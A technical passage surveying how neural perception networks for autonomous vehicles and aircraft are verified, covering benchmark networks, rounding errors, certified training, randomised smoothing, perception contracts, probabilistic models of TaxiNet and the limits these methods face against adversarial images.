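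The transformer benchmark uses two networks that were simplified to make verification possible. They have two or three layers and divide each 32-by-32-pixel image into only 4 or 16 patches. Transformers normally rescale their internal values by an amount that depends on the image, but these networks use fixed numbers instead. They classify only 60% and 62% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

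The perturbations in this benchmark are also the smallest possible in an ordinary image file, one grey level per pixel. But the benchmark excludes properties that a basic bounding method could already prove, so a verifier could settle more than 61.5% of all photographs.

### Stating what a detector must get right

A detector's output is much harder to judge than a classifier's, where the correct label only has to keep the highest score. The reduced YOLO network takes an image of 52 by 52 pixels and divides it into 13 by 13 cells. Each cell proposes five boxes, and each box has 25 numbers for its position, confidence and class scores. That makes 845 boxes and 21,125 output values for one image.

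For every permitted image, the benchmark requires at least one box to predict the object with enough confidence, but it can be a different box for different images. If one box does this only for the darker half of the images and another only for the brighter half, the property is true, but a verifier that checks each box separately over all the images cannot prove it.

The requirement also doesn't rule out extra boxes, so a network could pass while detecting a car that isn't there, which might make the vehicle brake. The benchmark applies the requirement to the network's raw output, not to what later software does with the boxes.

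A keypoint detector marks particular points in an image, such as the corners of a sign or the tail lights of a car. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified detectors that produce one heatmap per keypoint. A heatmap scores each position, and the detector picks the highest-scoring one, so a small change in scores can move the keypoint a long way. If the correct position scores 0.90 and one 40 pixels away scores 0.88, a perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.03 moves the keypoint 40 pixels.

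Earlier verification methods set a separate limit for each keypoint. Luo and Liu argue that this is too strict, because what matters to the vehicle is usually the combination. Suppose a system estimates the distance to a car from the gap between its tail lights:

distance = 1,000 × 1.5 / gap

where 1,000 is the focal length in pixels, 1.5 metres is the real distance between the lights, and the gap is in pixels. At 30 metres the gap is 50 pixels. If the gap may change by at most 2 pixels, the estimate stays between 28.8 and 31.3 metres. Separate limits can guarantee this only if they allow each light to move by at most 1 pixel. But if both lights shift 3 pixels to the right, the gap and the distance estimate don't change at all.

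Luo and Liu therefore write the permitted errors as linear inequalities that can involve several keypoints at once, such as "the right error minus the left error is at most 2". They define the set of images as all mixtures of a clean image and several altered versions of it, for example with part of the object covered, instead of limiting each pixel's change separately. The set has one free number per altered version, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

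Their method first calculates a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce from these images. It has the form

Z = C + α₁G₁ + α₂G₂ + … + αₘGₘ, with every α between −1 and 1

where C is a central set of heatmaps and each G is a direction in which they can vary together. A mixed-integer solver then looks for heatmaps in this set whose highest points break the limits. If there are none, the detector is robust for all the images. If the solver finds some, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated set may include heatmaps that no image produces.

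The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for every position in every heatmap to represent where the highest point is. Ten heatmaps of 64 by 64 positions would need 40,960 variables, so Luo and Liu also developed ways to make the problem smaller. They report that the joint limits still allowed proofs at strict error thresholds where separate limits failed.

### Rounding errors and opposite answers

Verifiers usually analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. Different processors add the terms of a layer's weighted sums in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

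This affected the 2025 results for the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which has 200 properties. NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 properties counted as both proved and refuted. Kaulen and colleagues had found that a counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another, so they recalculated the scores with a tolerance of 0.000001. NNV then received 19 penalties, and its score fell from 100 to 0.

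In 2026 the organisers no longer allowed any tolerance in a counterexample's input, because a tolerance can make a true property false. For example, the output of the two-pixel network stays below 0.75 for a budget of 0.12499, but it can pass 0.75 if each pixel may exceed that budget by 0.0001.

The organisers rerun every counterexample with the same version of the same software, which makes the decision repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference result is also rounded and that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

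A vehicle's processor can also make a network behave differently from the version that was verified. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier tested. An ordinary network is unlikely to react so strongly to rounding, but a proof about exact arithmetic does not strictly cover the network as it runs in a car.

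Verifiers can also contain programming errors. One benchmark includes properties with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. On its 60 tasks, the overall winner gave one wrong answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave eight. The organisers would eventually like every verifier to supply a proof that others can check, but they did not yet require one in 2026.

### The distance to a driving model

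OpenPilot's road image from 2019 has 131,072 pixels, 48 times as many as the reduced YOLO detector's image. Alpamayo 1, a driving model that NVIDIA announced in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, 72 times as many as VGG-16.

Parameter count is a poor guide here too, but the other obstacles also suggest that verifiers could not handle Alpamayo in 2026. It uses attention throughout, takes video from several cameras, and produces a written explanation and a path for the vehicle. Even if a verifier could bound its outputs, someone would still have to define which paths are acceptable in each scene. A robustness proof would also cover only small changes to one set of images.

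### Training a network to be provable

One response is to train networks that are easier to verify. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. The networks in a new 2026 benchmark used a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises

(1 − α) × loss on an attacked image + α × highest loss that interval arithmetic allows

With α = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training. A larger α puts more emphasis on the bounds, so training favours network weights that keep the intervals narrow.

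The two-pixel network is an example. Its first unit is a = max(0, p − q), and with a budget of 0.1 the interval bound on the output was 0.9, too high to prove that the output stays below 0.75. Suppose training changes the unit to a = max(0, p − q − 0.2). Its input now lies between −0.4 and 0, so the unit is always off for the permitted images. The interval bound falls to 0.7, which proves the property without a split. The drawback is that the unit no longer reacts when the two pixels differ by less than 0.2, so the network can't detect faint contrasts.

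The next table gives the accuracy of the six networks. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test photographs per network.

| Photographs and pixel budget | Network | Correct on clean images | Proved correct within the budget | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 grey levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
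| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 grey level | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The loss of accuracy is severe. The best adversarially trained network in RobustBench classifies 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 75.3% under attack with the same budget of eight grey levels. Some of the difference probably comes from that network's size and training data. Unlike the 35.5%, however, the 75.3% is a test result and has not been proved.

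The first two rows show how the verifier limits the research. The wide network is more accurate than the narrower one, but fewer of its cases were proved robust. If all its unanswered cases were robust, its proved share would rise to 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower network. These figures therefore don't show which network is more robust. The unanswered cases for all six networks took about 830 hours of computing.

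The competition used 60 of these properties and deliberately included many difficult ones. The winner proved 27 and found counterexamples to 11. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved none, so even networks trained for verification can need a lot of splitting.

### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't need to calculate bounds through the layers. It runs the network on many copies of an image, adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network chooses most often.

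Let p be the probability that the network chooses this class for a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that, if p is above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same for every perturbation with

‖x̃‖₂ < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 50%, 1 for 84% and 2.33 for 99%. The guarantee works because a perturbation much smaller than the noise barely changes the distribution of noisy copies. A perturbation of size σ can lower a probability of 84% to 50% at worst.

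The exact p is unknown, so a tester has to estimate a lower limit from a finite number of copies. The next table assumes that σ is 0.25, the network classifies all the copies alike, and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error. Dividing the permitted ‖x̃‖₂ by the square root of the number of input values gives the pixel budget that the guarantee covers.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Largest ‖x̃‖₂ | δ for the aircraft's 128 pixels | δ for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values | δ for OpenPilot's 131,072 pixels |
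|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.0017 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.0022 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | 0.084 | 0.017 | 0.0026 |

For OpenPilot's image, the guarantee covers less than one grey level (0.0039) per pixel, even with 100,000 copies. It is more useful against changes to a few pixels, because ‖x̃‖₂ is then small.

The network must also work despite the noise, which in this example has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels and could hide distant cars or faint lane markings. More noise raises the limit on ‖x̃‖₂ only if the network still gives the same answer for most of the noisy copies.

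The guarantee is probabilistic, and with a camera that takes 20 images a second, a 0.1% chance of error would allow one false guarantee every 50 seconds on average. Reducing the chance to one in a billion, or about one false guarantee in 1.6 years of continuous driving, lowers the permitted ‖x̃‖₂ for 1,000 copies only from 0.62 to 0.51. Computing time is the greater obstacle, since the car would have to run its network 20,000 times a second.

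Smoothing also works for a network that outputs a number, such as a lane position. The system takes the median output over the noisy copies, and a perturbation of size σ cannot move this median outside the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the outputs for noisy copies of the original image. If those percentiles are 0.4 metres apart, the median stays within that 0.4-metre range. The guarantee applies only to the median, so it does not protect a car that runs its network once per frame.

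## Full-size perception networks replaced by measured error bounds

Engineers can measure how far a perception network's estimates are from the truth, then prove that the vehicle stays safe for every error up to that size. The proof includes the controller and the vehicle's motion but not the network, so the network's size doesn't affect it. Like randomised smoothing, this approach needs no access to the network's weights, but it avoids running the network thousands of times per frame, which a car cannot do. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes approximations of this kind as practical, because traditional verification tools need too much computation for realistic networks.

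### An error bound for a lane keeper

Let d be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres, and let the camera's estimate be d + n, where the error n is at most e in either direction. In each step, a proportional controller removes a fixed share k of the estimated distance:

next d = d − k × (d + n) = (1 − k) × d − k × n

With k = 0.2, the car's next distance from the centre is at most 0.8 |d| + 0.2 e. If the car is within e of the centre now, it will stay within e at every later step, whatever order the errors come in. A car that starts further out moves towards this band. If the error bound is 0.4 metres and the car starts 0.7 metres off centre, it is at most 0.43 metres off after ten steps. On the highway where OpenPilot's car had 0.735 metres to spare, the proof works for any error bound below 0.735 metres.

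This car moves sideways directly, whereas a real one has to turn first and may overshoot. Errors that change sides at the right moments can then swing it further than a constant error, as they did with the taxiing aircraft. If the car overshoots by 20% of the distance it has to travel, its largest deviation a satisfies

a = e + 0.2 × (a + e), so a = 1.5 e

The error bound must then be below 0.49 metres.

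### Perception contracts

A single bound for the whole road is stricter than necessary, because a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger misreading than one near the line. A perception contract therefore defines a set of permitted estimates M(x) for each state x of the vehicle. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions for a set R of safe states:

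- Conformance: in every state in R, and in every environment considered, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, every estimate in M(x) leads to a command that keeps the vehicle in R.

Engineers can prove correctness because it depends only on the controller and the vehicle's motion. In practice, they use data to test conformance, which depends on the camera, the network and the weather.

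The permitted errors also depend on the safety rule. For the simple lane keeper with k = 0.2, the next table shows how much the camera may underestimate the distance from the centre.

| Distance from the centre | Rule: stay within 0.735 metres | Rule: never move further from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 3.68 metres | 0 metres |
| 0.4 metres | 2.08 metres | 0.40 metres |
| 0.7 metres | 0.88 metres | 0.70 metres |

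The second rule allows no error at the centre, because any misreading there moves the car outwards. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) encountered this effect in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, which tested LaneNet, a full-size lane detector that takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, on a simulated electric car. They divided positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15° into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell, they collected at least 300 images from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn.

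For each cell, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's average estimate from the true position and heading. The formula captures any systematic bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far left. An optimiser then found how far an estimate could be from this prediction without breaking the safety rule. They replaced the camera and network with the permitted estimates in the controller's C code, and a program checker proved the code obeyed the rule.

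Hsieh and colleagues call this replacement an abstraction. It is safe by construction, but it is uncertain how often the real network's estimates fall inside it. In the finest grid, over 90% did in several cells, but very few did in a band of cells through the centre. The rule required that a steering error combining position and heading never increase, so it allowed no misreading where this error was zero. Hsieh and colleagues argue that the gap at the centre matters little because the car is well placed there. A less strict rule could close the gap, as the first rule in the table does for the simple lane keeper.

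The share rose when the cells were smaller and when the test images showed only two-lane roads. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating it as the probability of a safe drive, because real conditions may differ from the sampled ones. An estimate outside the permitted set doesn't always cause a crash, but the proof no longer covers the drive. *VISION-SLS* (2026) used a constant error bound that covered 99.8% of the errors along a test trajectory. Even at that rate, a system processing 20 images a second would exceed the bound about 2.4 times a minute.

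Contracts can also help testers find conditions in which a vision-based system might be unsafe. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) refined contracts step by step for a landing aircraft and for a drone flying through gates. Their method identified such conditions, including a low sun.

### TaxiNet as a table of misreadings

An error bound treats all the errors within it alike, however rare they are. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses probabilities instead. It analyses Boeing's full-size TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, about 1,700 times as many input values as the taxiing network with 32 ReLUs.

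They sorted the aircraft's position into five classes and its heading into three, then counted how often TaxiNet chose each class on 11,108 images. The counts form confusion matrices, which are tables of true classes against estimated ones. This is the matrix for heading.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
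| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. At each step, the model draws an estimate of position and heading, the controller steers left, right or straight on, and the aircraft moves to its next class. A model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the routes that end in failure, defined as going more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35° away from it.

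In one such route, an aircraft that is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead wrongly turns right with a probability of 26.6%. It then fails to correct its course with a probability of 19.9%, and again with a probability of 17.2%, which takes it off the taxiway. The route's probability is the product of these three, or 0.9%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time monitor, a check that rejects images the network is likely to misread. They used 5,554 other images to find patterns of activity in the network's last layers that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5°. One pattern occurred in 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. When the monitor rejects an image, the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system stops the aircraft or enters a safe mode.

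The last two rows of the next table cover 29 steps from the centreline. They follow from the probabilities listed in the study but do not appear in it.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Images used | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Average position error | 1.19 metres | 1.07 metres |
| Average heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |
| Correct heading class | 70% | 76% |
| Chance of leaving the taxiway | 21% | 14% |
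| Chance of turning too far | 25% | 13% |

The model is coarse, and a single wrong command can move the aircraft by a whole position class, so the failure rates are not forecasts for Boeing's aircraft. But the comparison suggests that even a modest improvement in perception can make the loop noticeably safer. One such query takes less than 0.1 seconds.

### How confidence intervals enter the guarantee

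The percentages in a confusion matrix are estimates from a limited number of images. Suppose a vehicle fails if its network misreads two images in a row, and testers count 100 misreadings in 1,000 images. The estimated chance of failure for a given pair of images is 10% × 10% = 1%. But the 95% confidence interval for the misreading rate runs from 8.2% to 12.0%, so the chance of failure could range from 0.67% to 1.4%. With 10 misreadings in 100 images, the range would be 0.24% to 3.1%.

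Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated such ranges for the taxiing model, but could not go beyond a horizon of four steps within a two-hour limit. Even to reach four steps, they had to leave out transitions that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never classified "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.14%. In a shorter calculation, including the omitted transitions hardly changed the result.

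Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, put the intervals into the model, an interval Markov decision process that stores a range for each probability. The model checker uses the values within these ranges that make failure most likely. With confidence 1 − α, the ranges contain the true probabilities, and if they do, a run is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β.

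In the main test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint that its sensor located imprecisely. The test divided the area into 576 cells and used 200 estimates from each. With α = 5%, the guaranteed success rate was 69% from the far corner and 84% from the closest start tested. Every run in four sets of 1,000 simulations succeeded, so the guarantee is very cautious. The guarantee also depends on the size of the cells. In a separate comparison, it was 4% with cells 1 unit wide and 70% with cells 0.75 units wide.

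The first part of this guarantee has a gap because the published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within each cell but not across cells. If each cell's ranges hold with 95% confidence, up to 29 of the 576 cells could be expected to have a range that misses the true value. Covering all the cells together would require wider ranges, which would lower the guaranteed success rate.

### Checking the assumptions in a new place

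The ranges describe the environment where the engineers collected their data. Peper and colleagues therefore collect new data where the vehicle will operate and calculate the probability that the true rates there still lie within the old ranges.

If the network misreads 30 of 200 images in the new environment, and all misreading rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true rate lies in the earlier range of 8.2% to 12.0% is about 9%, a strong warning that the range may not hold there. With 20 misreadings in 200, the same rate as before, the probability is still only about 63%, because 200 images are too few to determine the rate precisely.

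The agent's results followed this pattern, with a calculated confidence between 65% and 78% in four unchanged environments and zero in ten where a constant offset of at least 2.45 units distorted the sensor's estimates. At an offset of 2.45, only about half of the runs succeeded. Peper and colleagues left out smaller offsets because they could not clearly classify those environments as inside or outside the model. A vehicle may well meet such small changes more often than large ones, and they are harder to detect.

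The reported confidence is also the median over all cells, so it can be high even if the ranges are wrong in many of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But their formal guarantee requires the ranges to hold throughout the model.

Their only test with camera images used the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They report a guaranteed success rate of 99.9% from two starting states, but in both states the car is near the goal and at or close to its top speed.

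### Correcting estimates on the road

A contract predicts estimates from the true state, which is unknown while the car is driving. Miao and colleagues therefore reversed it, so that each estimate gives a set of possible true states. If the camera-based estimate of the distance to the car ahead is 30 metres and past data suggest a true distance of 22 to 34 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 22 metres. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already made a similar reversal by mapping each estimate to its possible error.

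Miao and colleagues produced the set by training a network with random weights, whose output varies slightly each time it runs. They tested the method in CARLA on a car that used LaneNet and a YOLO detector to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

The car was safe on all 54 trips with perfect perception, but on only nine with the networks, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 trips safe, and these took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. On the remaining 12, the true state was sometimes outside the calculated set, so the contract's conformance condition did not hold. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

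The choice of controller also mattered. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller but only six of 15 with another, although the roads, weather and perception networks were the same.

### When an adversary chooses the errors

Errors measured on ordinary images do not bound the errors an adversary can cause. The small taxiing network did well in ordinary tests, yet faint pixel changes caused its aircraft to leave the taxiway. Adding random noise to the test images would not have revealed the danger either.

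A proof based on a worst-case bound covers every sequence of errors within the bound, including one that an adversary times to swing the vehicle from side to side. The Markov models lack this protection because they draw each misreading independently. In the three-step route off the taxiway, the three misreadings have a combined probability of 0.9% if they are independent. If the same glare caused all three, the combined probability could be as high as 17%, the probability of the least likely misreading.

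The independence assumption also affects the prediction for the monitor, which rejects 17.9% of images. If rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about three in 100 million, but a low sun on an ordinary evening could cause the monitor to reject ten consecutive images. The aircraft would then stop much more often than the model predicts.

Hsieh and colleagues argue that an analysis of the whole vehicle can ignore occasional perception errors because physical motion is smooth. This argument works well for isolated errors, but not for attacks like the dirty road patches, which mislead the network in many frames in a row.

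Monitors are the usual defence against errors that testing missed. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends them because measures taken before deployment are often not enough. But TaxiNet's monitor was trained to recognise ordinary mistakes, and nobody tested it on adversarial images. An attacker who knows the weights and the monitor's rules could search for an image that misleads the network and also passes the check. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a monitor could instead test each image for local robustness, if the test were fast enough. For a network of this size, such a test would face the limits of today's verifiers.

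Engineers could also widen the error bound to cover perturbations. If ordinary errors are at most 0.2 metres and a perturbation can move the estimate by at most another 0.25 metres, the total is 0.45 metres, which the lane keeper with overshoot can tolerate. The 0.25 is only a guess unless it comes from a proof about the network. Widening the bound does not help against an attack that shifts the estimate by a metre, because the controller cannot guarantee safety with errors that large.

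Validation in the new environment works best for changes that affect many images, such as fog. If an adversarial patch on one road in a thousand made the network misread every frame there, the average misreading rate would rise only from 10% to about 10.1%, well within the range of 8.2% to 12.0%.
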